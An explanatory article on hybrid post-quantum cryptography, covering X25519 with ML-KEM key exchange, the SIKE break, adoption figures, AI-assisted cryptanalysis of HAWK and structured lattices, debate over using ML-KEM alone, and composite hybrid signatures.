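If a quantum computer later breaks X25519, the attacker can take g^x and g^y from the recording and compute the second half of the 64-byte string. The first half is still 256 unknown bits. HKDF mixes both halves into every key, so knowing one of them reveals nothing about the page. The attacker might hope to skip the key exchange and attack the cipher that encrypts the page, usually AES. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains why that is unpromising: the best-known quantum method for guessing AES keys is not practical. (Cloudflare runs a network that relays traffic between visitors and a large share of the world's websites.)

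The hybrid's designers mainly had this case in mind, and it has come closer. Cloudflare cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney that fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break RSA-2048, down from earlier estimates of about 20 million. No existing machine comes near either figure. RSA is an older public-key method than X25519, but Shor's algorithm defeats both.

The second case is a mathematical attack that breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. The attacker recovers the first half of the string from the public key and the ciphertext, but not the second half, so the session is only as safe as one that used X25519 alone. There is no sign of such an attack so far. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published new results on lattice problems, but according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks need quantum computers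 that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

If an attacker breaks both halves, they can join the two secrets, run the key schedule with the recorded transcript and read everything, including passwords. The breaks can happen years apart. An attacker could recover the ML-KEM secret in 2032, store it, and recover the X25519 secret with a quantum computer in 2045. A single quantum computer could also break both halves if someone found a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind ML-KEM. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for closely related problems, and cryptographers had to take that possibility seriously for ten days, until experts found a fundamental error in the algorithm.

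A break can also expose more sessions if the software reuses keys instead of making new ones each time. TLS 1.3 permits a browser to reuse a public key, and anyone who works out the matching private key can then attack all the sessions that used it. Stebila and colleagues recommend against reuse, but they still require any KEM in their design to remain secure under it. Some simpler lattice schemes don't meet this requirement, because an attacker can recover a reused private key after a few thousand exchanges.

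The two halves can also fail together when neither algorithm is broken. Both need random numbers, and a server normally gets them from a single generator. The generator's output includes the random message inside the ML-KEM ciphertext, which the browser recovers exactly, so a malicious visitor can collect raw output from the generator by connecting to the server. That output is useless unless the generator is flawed, in which case the visitor may be able to work out its internal state and predict what it will produce next, including both of the server's secrets for the next customer. There is a precedent in Dual EC, a generator standardised by NIST with a suspected back door, which researchers showed how to exploit in TLS in 2014. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out the danger and refer implementers to standard guidance on random numbers, but the hybrid has no defence against it.

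### The trials with SIKE

Google began testing the first large-scale hybrid in Chrome in July 2016. The experiment, CECPQ1, combined X25519 with a lattice method, New Hope, for a small fraction of the connections between Chrome and Google's servers. It ended that November. In December 2018, Google announced a successor, CECPQ2, which used a different lattice method, NTRU-HRSS.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare compared CECPQ2, which used the lattice-based scheme NTRU-HRSS, with a variant, CECPQ2b, which paired X25519 with SIKE. They wanted to know whether small messages or fast computation mattered more. SIKE's public key was only 330 bytes, against 1,138 for NTRU-HRSS, but its arithmetic was much slower. CECPQ2 performed better on most connections.

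Others were preparing to use SIKE at about the same time. Franziskus Kiefer and Krzysztof Kwiatkowski, later the first-named author of RFC 10024, drafted a specification for pairing elliptic curves with SIDH, SIKE's underlying protocol. Matt Campagna and Eric Crockett drafted another that covered SIKE and a code-based method, BIKE. In November 2019 Amazon Web Services added hybrids of this kind to its commercial Key Management Service, which stores encryption keys for businesses, but customers had to choose to use them.

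The July 2022 break of SIKE did not expose these users' traffic. Anyone who had recorded a CECPQ2b session in 2019 could now recover the SIKE secret, but they still needed the X25519 secret to read the session. If the companies had tested SIKE alone, an attacker could have read the recording that summer.

Users whose sessions used SIKE accepted slower connections in return for protection against future quantum computers, and those sessions have now lost that protection. They are as secure as 2019 sessions that used X25519 alone. Users whom the experiment happened to assign to the lattice version are better off, since nobody has published a practical attack on NTRU-HRSS. This is an inference from how the hybrids work, not a finding about particular users, but it leaves little room for doubt because the attack on SIKE does not help against X25519.

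### Whether SIKE made engineers adopt hybrids

SIKE's failure illustrates the value of hybrids well, but the reasoning for them dates from before 2019. Cloudflare turned its hybrid on by default in October 2022, as heise online's *Cloudflare Report* mentions, less than three months after Castryck and Decru posted their attack on SIKE. However, Cloudflare (2026) dates the start of its preparations to 2019.

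When Google announced CECPQ1 in 2016, it explained that the new algorithm might turn out to be breakable even with ordinary computers, in which case the elliptic curve would still give users the best security then available. Proposals for a "quantum-safe hybrid" in TLS were already circulating at the IETF. Stebila and colleagues say a workshop in Mountain View, California, in January 2019 directly prompted their own document. OpenSSH made a hybrid its default in April 2022, three months before the break. It combined X25519 with the lattice method NTRU Prime, and its developers described X25519 as a backstop in case somebody found a weakness in the newer algorithm.

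After the break, designers continued to make much the same case. Signal said in 2023 that it had confidence in Kyber but didn't want to rely on it alone. RFC 9954 argues that many post-quantum algorithms are new and less deeply studied than traditional ones. It adds that some users must keep a traditional algorithm to comply with US federal rules, a reason unrelated to security. The RFC mentions SIKE only in its list of references.

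So the claim is wrong about where hybrids came from. The break of SIKE may well have made them harder to argue against, because it was a real example of a failure that had been hypothetical, but nobody can say how much that mattered, since the largest deployments were already under way.

### Speed and failed connections

Compared with X25519 alone, the hybrid adds 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other. Sending both takes about two milliseconds on a 10-megabit-per-second connection. ML-KEM's arithmetic is fast, so most of the overhead comes from the size of the messages.

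Measurements on real connections agree with this, except on the slowest ones. When Google tested CECPQ1, which sent somewhat larger messages than ML-KEM does, the median connection took one millisecond longer, the slowest 5% took 20 milliseconds longer, and the slowest 1% took 150 milliseconds longer. In 2024 Google reported that a hybrid with Kyber lengthened the median TLS handshake in desktop Chrome by about 4%. A person loading a web page would not notice these median delays, but someone on a poor mobile connection might notice the longer ones.

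Compatibility caused more trouble. Most networks carry packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, and a browser's first message used to fit into one. With a 1,216-byte share, it often needs two. TLS has always allowed this, but some servers and firewalls treated the first packet as the whole message. When Chrome turned the Kyber hybrid on by default for desktop computers in April 2024, connections through such equipment hung or failed. Administrators had to update the equipment or switch the hybrid off. This fault had gone unnoticed for years because no browser had sent such a long first message by default.

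Classic McEliece, a much older code-based KEM, would not fit into this design because TLS limits a key share to 65,535 bytes and the smallest Classic McEliece public key is 261,120 bytes. Engineers who want a second post-quantum algorithm in the handshake have to choose one whose keys fit within that limit.

The trials had used pre-standard versions of Kyber, and NIST's final ML-KEM was not compatible with them. Browsers and servers therefore moved to a new method number, and RFC 10024 formally retires the old ones. Users did not notice the change, and both sides could still fall back on plain X25519 while it took place.

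### How much traffic uses the hybrid

The best public figures come from Cloudflare, which counts connections to sites on its network. At the start of 2025, 29% of human web traffic there used post-quantum encryption, according to InfoQ (2025). Cloudflare announced that the share had passed half in the last week of October 2025, and by April 2026 it was over 65%. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* cites the company's latest announcement, which put the share at 73% of browser connections in December 2026.

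Adoption is lower in automated traffic than in human traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data and includes bots, puts adoption at 57.3% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year before.

These numbers mostly measure browser support. Cloudflare has enabled the hybrid on every site it serves, so whether a connection uses it depends on the visitor's software. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 131 and in Firefox from version 132. Most of the growth came from automatic browser updates, which required no decision from users. The share of connections using the hybrid could be much lower on servers outside Cloudflare's network.

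A visit to a site behind Cloudflare also involves a second connection, from Cloudflare's network to the *origin server*, the machine where the site's owner keeps the content. Only 18% of origin servers supported post-quantum key exchange in December 2026. The browser may therefore show a hybrid connection while the second connection uses X25519 alone, and an attacker can record the traffic there to try to decrypt it later. Cloudflare itself warns that its support gives full protection only if the other end supports the same algorithms.

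The hybrid also protects only the key exchange. Servers still mostly prove their identity with traditional signatures, which an attacker with a quantum computer could forge to impersonate a website during a live connection. In April 2026, Cloudflare aimed to replace those signatures by 2029. In December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the target to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research.

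## When both layers can fail, and whether the second is worth keeping

A hybrid protects a connection unless both of its algorithms fail. Two layers nearly always have something in common, so a single event could defeat both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

### What two layers can share

The most obvious way for both layers to fail together is through shared mathematics. RSA and X25519 rest on different problems, but Shor's algorithm solves both, so a hybrid of the two would add no protection against a quantum computer. A hybrid of ML-KEM and NTRU, an older lattice scheme, would have a similar weakness, because both use lattices with extra algebraic regularity and a new way of exploiting that regularity might work on both.

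Layers can also share parts unrelated to the hard problem. Both usually take their random numbers from one generator, both secrets pass through one hash function, and most programs get both algorithms from one code library. In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, one of the most common libraries, let strangers read pieces of a server's memory over the internet. A bug of that kind would expose both ML-KEM and X25519 secrets. The layers may also share a supplier. A company that makes the chip or compiles the software can weaken both algorithms, by mistake or on a government's orders.

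Suppose, as a made-up example, that each layer has a 5% chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's risk comes from a shared cause that makes both fail. That cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring. Each layer also has a 4.5% risk of its own, and the chance that both fail from their separate risks is 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.2%. The total chance that both fail is then about 0.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent layers.

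A third layer helps little if it is exposed to the same shared cause. The chance of losing all the layers falls only from 0.7% to 0.51%, because the shared cause still accounts for 0.5%. With three independent layers, the chance would be about 0.01%. Nobody knows the real percentages for ML-KEM or X25519, but this calculation suggests that designers should look for shared causes to remove before they add more layers.

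### The attack on HAWK

New attacks on well-studied algorithms used to come from a small number of specialists. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had taken about 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that uses structured lattices. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition for additional quantum-resistant signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the discovery cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

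Roughly speaking, HAWK's public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and the secret key removes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently. Claude found such a symmetry, and for HAWK-256, the smallest size, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

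The CyberSec Guru's *Claude AI Finds New Weaknesses in Post-Quantum Cryptography and AES* explains that HAWK's designers made HAWK-256 small as a practice target to encourage attacks, and that nobody recovered keys for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, the sizes meant for real use. Those sizes are still impractical to attack. But the new method halves the effective key size, so the designers would have to double HAWK's keys to restore its strength, and small keys were much of its appeal. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June. According to press reports, HAWK's developer said within about a day of the announcement that he was withdrawing HAWK.

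NIST's review worked in this case, since HAWK fell before anyone had deployed it. The more worrying part for hybrids is the range of other targets. The same model sped up the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. It broke weakened forms of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and made small gains against the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. None of these results threatens a full algorithm in use today. (The AES attack would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.)

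These targets have little mathematics in common with each other or with HAWK. If one research tool can make progress on all of them, it could also become a common cause of failure. Unrelated algorithms might then be broken in the same year, when a hybrid's designers had expected the breaks to be decades apart. This is an inference from a handful of results, and the models may be good at attacking weakened ciphers and young schemes but make little progress on mature ones. Even so, it is a reason to be careful about multiplying the layers' small probabilities of failure as if they were independent.

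### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers from an unreleased version of Claude, this time on lattices. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the signature scheme NIST standardised alongside it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose and respond to breaks, published its view of the papers the same day. Several of its members had seen the results two weeks earlier.

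The algorithm exploits the structure that makes ML-KEM compact. An unstructured lattice scheme works with a large grid of unrelated numbers. In ML-KEM-768, the grid consists of nine blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns. The first row of each block determines the rest, because each row is the one above it shifted by one place, with the number that wraps around to the other end changing sign. This saves a great deal of space and time, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to use.

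CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of a block, k is the number of blocks along each side of the grid, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this is *quasi-polynomial*, which grows much more slowly than the exponential running times that designers rely on. A simplified version of the formula, n^(log n) with logarithms in base two, gives 2^64 steps for n = 256, 2^81 for n = 512 and 2^100 for n = 1,024. If the number of steps grew exponentially from the same starting point, it would be 2^64, 2^128 and 2^256.

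The real algorithm needs far more operations than that simplified version. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking ML-KEM-512, the smallest standard size. (The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.) The best previously known attacks need far fewer operations and are still far out of reach. The new algorithm beats them only when n is very large, but all three sizes of ML-KEM keep n at 256 and raise k instead, from 2 to 3 to 4.

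So the result doesn't weaken ML-KEM as people use it today. But it does show that the structure gives quantum computers an advantage that cryptographers hadn't known about, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It isn't yet known whether any improvement will reduce the resources needed for the attack at n = 256. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

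Nobody can test the algorithm by running it, because the machine it needs doesn't exist. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published its main claims in a form that Lean 4, a proof-checking program, can verify. This makes a basic error like the one that invalidated Yilei Chen's algorithm in 2024 less likely, although people still have to check that the formal statements match the papers' claims.

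There was another earlier attempt besides Chen's. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired Shor's algorithm, posted a draft that claimed a fast quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem. Such a solution would also make some lattice problems easy. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry replied with a theorem that appears to rule out his approach. They know of no way around it, but they don't claim that none exists. Simon revised his paper in October, and the theorem still stands.

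This activity matters because researchers have only a short history of studying quantum attacks on lattices. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2024) says that attacks using ordinary computers have failed for decades, but that there has been much less research into quantum attacks. ML-KEM has therefore been tested least against quantum attackers, the kind it was designed to stop.

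There has also been some theoretical progress on attacks that use ordinary computers. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time. They build on another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. CIRG treats these attacks as separate from Anthropic's work, which found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice scheme.

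### Doubts about the elliptic curve

A hybrid includes X25519 in case someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. That backup also came into question on 2 December, two days after the lattice papers. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography. The agencies didn't name the affected systems. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms.

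The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA asks operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA, and it accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda inferred that the new attack runs on ordinary computers because the announcement mentioned quantum computing as a separate concern.

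Other readers are more cautious. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA never described the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. The list may just restate an old policy. The agencies also said that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, agrees in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that some curves no longer seem strong enough, but describes interpreting the list as reading tea leaves.

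The announcement makes it fairly clear that something in use has lost strength. It may be the 256-bit curves, which would fit the evidence, but this is only a plausible guess because it rests mostly on what the NSA left out.

If the guess is right, anyone with the attack and enough money could decrypt recordings of connections that use X25519 alone, without waiting for a quantum computer. ML-KEM would still protect connections that use the hybrid. Engineers added X25519 to the hybrid in case the newer algorithm failed, but the hybrid would now be protecting people against a failure of the older one. Valsorda therefore wants everyone to move to the hybrid as fast as possible.

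From then on, however, the hybrid would offer less protection, because X25519 might already be broken if someone later found a way to break ML-KEM on ordinary computers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' standard for TLS includes a stronger pair, ML-KEM-1024 with P-384. If the new attack only partly weakens elliptic curves, a larger curve may still be strong enough.

### Adding a second quantum-resistant family

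Adding an elliptic curve to a lattice-based algorithm doesn't help against a quantum computer that can also run a practical attack on structured lattices. To withstand that attack, a connection needs two algorithms that both resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. CIRG recommends hybrids with different mathematical foundations, and one of its members, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, told Fortune much the same, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

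The code-based HQC is the natural algorithm to pair with ML-KEM. The table below follows from how the algorithms work, assuming a sound combiner and no attack on HQC.

| What happens | ML-KEM alone | X25519 + ML-KEM | ML-KEM + HQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers can break X25519 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Ordinary computers can break ML-KEM | Exposed | Safe until a large quantum computer exists | Safe |
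| A large quantum computer runs Shor's algorithm | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A large quantum computer can also break ML-KEM | Exposed | Exposed | Safe |
| An attacker can predict the random numbers | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The drawback is size. The following figures are for the same strength level as ML-KEM-768, except for the P-384 pair, which is stronger.

| Combination | Public keys (bytes) | Ciphertexts (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
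|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 | 1,088 | 2,272 |
| X25519 + ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 | 1,120 | 2,336 |
| P-384 + ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 | 1,665 | 3,330 |
| ML-KEM-768 + HQC | about 5,700 | about 10,100 | about 15,800 |
| ML-KEM-768 + Classic McEliece | about 525,300 | about 1,200 | about 526,600 |

HQC would fit into a TLS handshake. On a 10-megabit connection it would add about 11 milliseconds, compared with two for ML-KEM. The delay could be longer because a server normally sends only about 14,600 bytes before waiting for the browser to confirm receipt. HQC's ciphertext would take up most of that, so adding larger quantum-resistant signatures might require another round trip. Web companies would probably resist the extra delay for ordinary pages, but an embassy sending cables could easily tolerate it.

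Classic McEliece is impractical for the web but better suited to partners who communicate for years. They can exchange the half-megabyte key once, perhaps in person, and each new session then needs a ciphertext of less than 200 bytes. Rosenpass, a program that adds quantum-resistant keys to private networks, works this way, using Classic McEliece for long-term keys and Kyber for the new keys it makes for each session.

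Of the two code-based schemes, Classic McEliece is more independent of ML-KEM than HQC is. HQC and ML-KEM both hide a secret in linear equations with small errors added, and both use repeating patterns to keep their keys short. Anthropic's algorithm applies to a kind of pattern that HQC doesn't use, and nobody has published an attack that carries over from one scheme to the other. Still, a general advance in solving noisy equations might weaken both. Classic McEliece is based on a 1978 design and avoids repeating patterns, which is why its keys are so large. Where those keys fit, it is the better choice for somebody who mainly fears that a single advance will break both layers.

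An unstructured lattice scheme such as FrodoKEM is a possible compromise, though it sends about 16,000 bytes in each direction. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for it. Pairing it with ML-KEM would protect against attacks that depend on the structure of ML-KEM's lattices, but a quantum algorithm for lattices in general would break both schemes.

None of these pairs is ready for ordinary websites. The four frameworks of Connolly and colleagues combine only one quantum-resistant component with one traditional one, although the older combiners of Giacon and colleagues accept any set of KEMs. In 2026 NIST was still writing the draft standard for HQC. CIRG has urged NIST and other bodies to give priority to more schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. Some of its members have spent their careers on lattices, so they aren't promoting their own work with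 this advice.

### ML-KEM on its own

Some cryptographers want stronger second layers, while others would prefer none. In 2025 the IETF group that maintains TLS took up Deirdre Connolly's draft for using ML-KEM by itself. The proposal started a long argument.

The NSA has been the most important supporter of using ML-KEM alone. Its rules for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, require ML-KEM-1024, the largest size, for key exchange. From January 2027, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. In earlier guidance, the NSA said it had enough confidence in ML-KEM not to require a hybrid. It argued that a second algorithm makes products more complicated, and that buyers would have to migrate twice, once to the hybrid and again when the elliptic curve became useless.

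The December guidance relaxes this position by directing operators who need a hybrid to the TLS standard of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* notes that the appendix still requires ML-KEM-1024. Valsorda takes the change as permission to use X25519 with ML-KEM-768, because that pair is the most widely available option and the NSA is in a hurry. His reading may be too generous, since P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 would fit the NSA's own rules better.

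Before the November results, European agencies differed on hybrids. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists the main papers from France's ANSSI, published in January 2022 and December 2023, and from Germany's BSI, which updated its recommendations in February 2024. At that time both agencies wanted quantum-resistant key exchange to run alongside a traditional algorithm, because the newer schemes had been studied less. ANSSI expected to make the second layer optional only after about 2030. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was closer to the NSA's position. Its guidance from the same period accepted hybrids as a temporary measure and advised anyone using one to plan a simple move to a quantum-resistant algorithm alone. After the November results, the NCSC urged organisations to continue their migration and to build systems whose algorithms they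 can replace quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

Daniel J. Bernstein has been the most persistent critic of using ML-KEM alone. He designed the curve that X25519 uses and helped design Classic McEliece, so he knows the alternatives well and has a stake in them. He argued to the IETF in 2025 that the elliptic curve adds almost no overhead and protects users if somebody breaks ML-KEM or finds a flaw in its software. He cited SIKE as an example. He also suspected the NSA's motives, because the agency has a history of weakening standards.

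Bernstein has a more technical objection to the theory behind structured lattices. Supporters often cite a 2012 paper by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev, which proves that a problem closely related to ML-KEM's is at least as hard as certain problems on *ideal lattices*, the most highly structured kind. This proof is reassuring only if those ideal-lattice problems are hard. Bernstein argues on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that attacks have damaged ideal lattices so badly that no expert would now build on them. His point weakens the guarantee but doesn't provide an attack, since ML-KEM's problem could be hard even if the ideal-lattice problems are easy. Anthropic's algorithm gives his general suspicion of structure some support that it lacked a year earlier.

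Supporters of the draft replied that it would force nobody to give up hybrids. Some customers have to follow the NSA's rules, and a written specification helps them do so consistently. The group's chairs judged there was enough agreement to take up the draft, and Bernstein appealed. Valsorda also argues that if the NSA had opposed hybrids to leave users with one weak layer, it would hardly recommend them in an emergency. He takes the December guidance as evidence that the agency only wanted simplicity. That seems reasonable, though the agency's motive has little bearing on whether simplicity was worth the risk.

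### What the extra layer costs

The main burden of using X25519 alongside ML-KEM-768 is the extra code and labour. X25519 adds only 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM-768 already needs, an increase of less than 3%, and nobody seriously argues that users would notice.

On the public web, browsers have to keep X25519 for as long as they need to reach servers that support nothing newer, so dropping the hybrid would remove only the few lines of code that join the two secrets. A company that makes military radios, however, controls both ends of the connection. If it used ML-KEM alone, it could remove the elliptic-curve code, along with its tests, its certificates and any flaws in it.

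The second migration can usually wait. Once quantum computers can break X25519, a hybrid of it and ML-KEM will be about as secure as ML-KEM alone, so its owner can remove X25519 during a later update or leave it in place. Only organisations whose rules ban the old algorithm have to remove it by a deadline. Federal agencies, which must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030, may well prefer to migrate only once.

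Despite these drawbacks, the hybrid can still protect a connection if somebody breaks ML-KEM on ordinary computers. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the chance of such a break is 5%. If X25519 holds up in 95% of those cases, the hybrid reduces the risk of exposure from 5% to 0.25%. If Valsorda is right about the curves and X25519 has only an even chance of holding, the hybrid still reduces the risk to 2.5%. The extra code could introduce a flaw that exposes the whole connection. But X25519 software is old and heavily tested, and such a flaw would have to be far more likely than experience suggests to cancel the benefit.

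X25519 is worth keeping for most internet traffic. The case is weaker for secrets that must last for decades, because X25519 stops protecting them once an attacker has a large quantum computer. Their owners would gain more from a code-based second layer such as HQC, and if they have room for its 13,500 bytes, another 64 for X25519 will make no difference.

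## Doubling signatures, hash functions and commitments

A hybrid key exchange keeps a conversation secret, but it doesn't prove who is at the other end. Signatures prove that, and they also protect software updates, contracts and inspection reports. Doubling a signature looks easier than doubling a key exchange, because it doesn't require merging two secrets into one. The signer signs the same message with two algorithms, and the combiner is just a rule that the verifier accepts the message only if both signatures are valid.

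### Why both signatures must verify

Suppose a software company signs its updates with both ML-DSA and Ed25519, a signature scheme built on the same curve as X25519, and customers' computers require both signatures. Someone who has learned to forge Ed25519 signatures still can't produce an update that the computers will accept, because they lack a valid ML-DSA signature.

The proof turns any attack on the pair into an attack on each scheme. An attacker who can forge the pair can also forge the signature of a target who signs only with ML-DSA. The attacker first generates an Ed25519 key. Whenever the attack needs the pair's signature on a message, the attacker gets the ML-DSA half from the target and produces the Ed25519 half directly. The attack ends with both signatures on a message that the target never signed, and the ML-DSA half is a forgery against the target. The same argument works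 with the two schemes swapped, so the chance of forging the pair is no higher than the chance of forging the stronger scheme.

If the verifier accepted a message when only one of the two signatures was valid, the pair would be only as strong as the weaker scheme. A company can end up with this rule by accident during a migration, when new software checks both signatures and old software checks only the one it supports.

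The pair loses strong unforgeability, a property that a single scheme may have. If the company signs the same update twice, and both algorithms use fresh randomness, an attacker can combine the ML-DSA half of one pair with the Ed25519 half of the other. The result is a valid pair that the company never issued, for an update that it did sign. The ordinary guarantee, EUF-CMA (existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack), covers only new messages, while strong unforgeability also rules out new signatures on messages already signed. The difference matters only to software that treats a signature as a unique serial number.

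### Stripping a signature

An attacker can also delete one signature of a pair and present the message with only the other, which is called a *stripping attack*. Suppose a laboratory signs a report with ML-DSA and RSA, and an attacker removes the ML-DSA signature and sends the report to an office whose software supports only RSA. The software finds a valid RSA signature and accepts the report.

Stripping can do harm even though the laboratory did sign the report, because the office cannot tell that a second signature ever existed. Once somebody can forge RSA signatures, a forged report will look exactly like a genuine one stripped of its ML-DSA signature. Stripping can also move a message into a setting the signer never intended, since the laboratory may never have meant to issue reports under RSA alone.

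*Transitioning to a Quantum-Resistant Public Key Infrastructure* (Bindel, Herath et al., 2017) introduced non-separability, which prevents this. A hybrid signature is *non-separable* if an attacker can't split it into component signatures that pass as ordinary ones. The IETF's *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* (RFC 9955, 2026) sorts this property into classes by strength. Under weak non-separability, a stripped signature may still verify, but it carries evidence that it was part of a pair. Under strong non-separability, it doesn't verify. In the strictest class, strong non-separability with simultaneous verification, a verifier also can't finish checking one half without checking the other.

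Non-separability conflicts with backward compatibility. The easiest way to introduce a new signature is to put it in an optional part of a certificate that old software ignores, so that nobody has to upgrade at once. But old software then checks only the old signature, which gives an attacker the same result as stripping. Bindel and colleagues tried several ways of adding hybrid signatures to certificates, secure connections and email while keeping old software working, but found that some of the software still couldn't handle the larger certificates.

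### The IETF's composite signatures

The IETF's main answer is the *composite* signature, which treats the two keys as one key and the two signatures as one signature. The signer doesn't sign the message M directly. Both algorithms sign a longer string,

M' = prefix || label || context || hash of M,

where the prefix is the same for every composite signature, the label names the exact pair of algorithms, and the context is an optional string chosen by the application. (The format also records the context's length.)

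If an attacker removes the ML-DSA half, the RSA half is still a valid signature on M' but not on M, so an office that checks it against the report will reject it. The attacker could instead present M' as the message, but M' begins with a fixed phrase that marks it as part of a composite signature, and the rest is mostly a hash, so it doesn't look like a report. Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues (2025) included the prefix in *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure and CMS* so that software that checks only traditional signatures could detect stripping. An earlier draft, the IETF's *Composite ML-DSA* (2024), claimed only weak non-separability for this kind of marker.

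No marker can stop someone who has broken RSA from forging an RSA signature, without any prefix, under the RSA half of a composite key. Any verifier that accepts the RSA key by itself will accept the forgery. The standard therefore forbids using a component key anywhere else, as the IRTF draft does for hybrid KEMs. Reusing component keys also lets an attacker combine halves of different signatures. Suppose a signer has registered three composite keys: one with ML-DSA key A and RSA key B, one with A and C, and one with D and B. An attacker can take the ML-DSA half of a signature made under A and C, add the RSA half of a signature on the same message made under D and B, and obtain a signature under A and B that the signer never made. One proposed remedy adds a hash of the whole composite public key to M', so that a half made under one composite key does not verify under another.

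The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves the IETF's standards, approved composite ML-DSA on 22 April 2026. The IESG's announcement, *Protocol Action* (2026), recommends it to operators who want extra protection against a break or a catastrophic bug in ML-DSA and for whom EUF-CMA security is enough. The specification is now RFC 10073, according to *Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), an announcement by the security software company wolfSSL. The RFC defines 18 combinations of ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme.

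Adding an elliptic-curve signature to ML-DSA takes little extra data. The sizes below are sums of the component sizes, most of which come from Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. Those for the two larger versions of ML-DSA come from Live Trading News' *How ML-DSA-87 Opens the Door to Government Contracts*, which promotes a vendor but copies the sizes from NIST's standard.

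| Combination | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 alone | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 alone | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-44 + Ed25519 | 1,344 | 2,484 |
| ML-DSA-44 + RSA-2048 | 1,584 | 2,676 |
| ML-DSA-65 + Ed25519 | 1,984 | 3,373 |
| ML-DSA-87 + P-384 | about 2,690 | about 4,730 |
| ML-DSA-44 + SLH-DSA-128s (not in RFC 10073) | 1,344 | 10,276 |

Few people use composites so far. wolfSSL has the component algorithms but is waiting for customers to ask for the combinations before implementing them. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple has committed to composites for encrypted and signed email but chose a different certificate format for websites. Other drafts would add composites to more protocols. *Composite Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm (ML-DSA) for use in Cryptographic Message Syntax* (Ounsworth,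 Gray and colleagues, 2026) covers signed messages, and *ML-DSA 44/Ed255192 Composite Signatures in SSH* (Miller) covers logins to servers.

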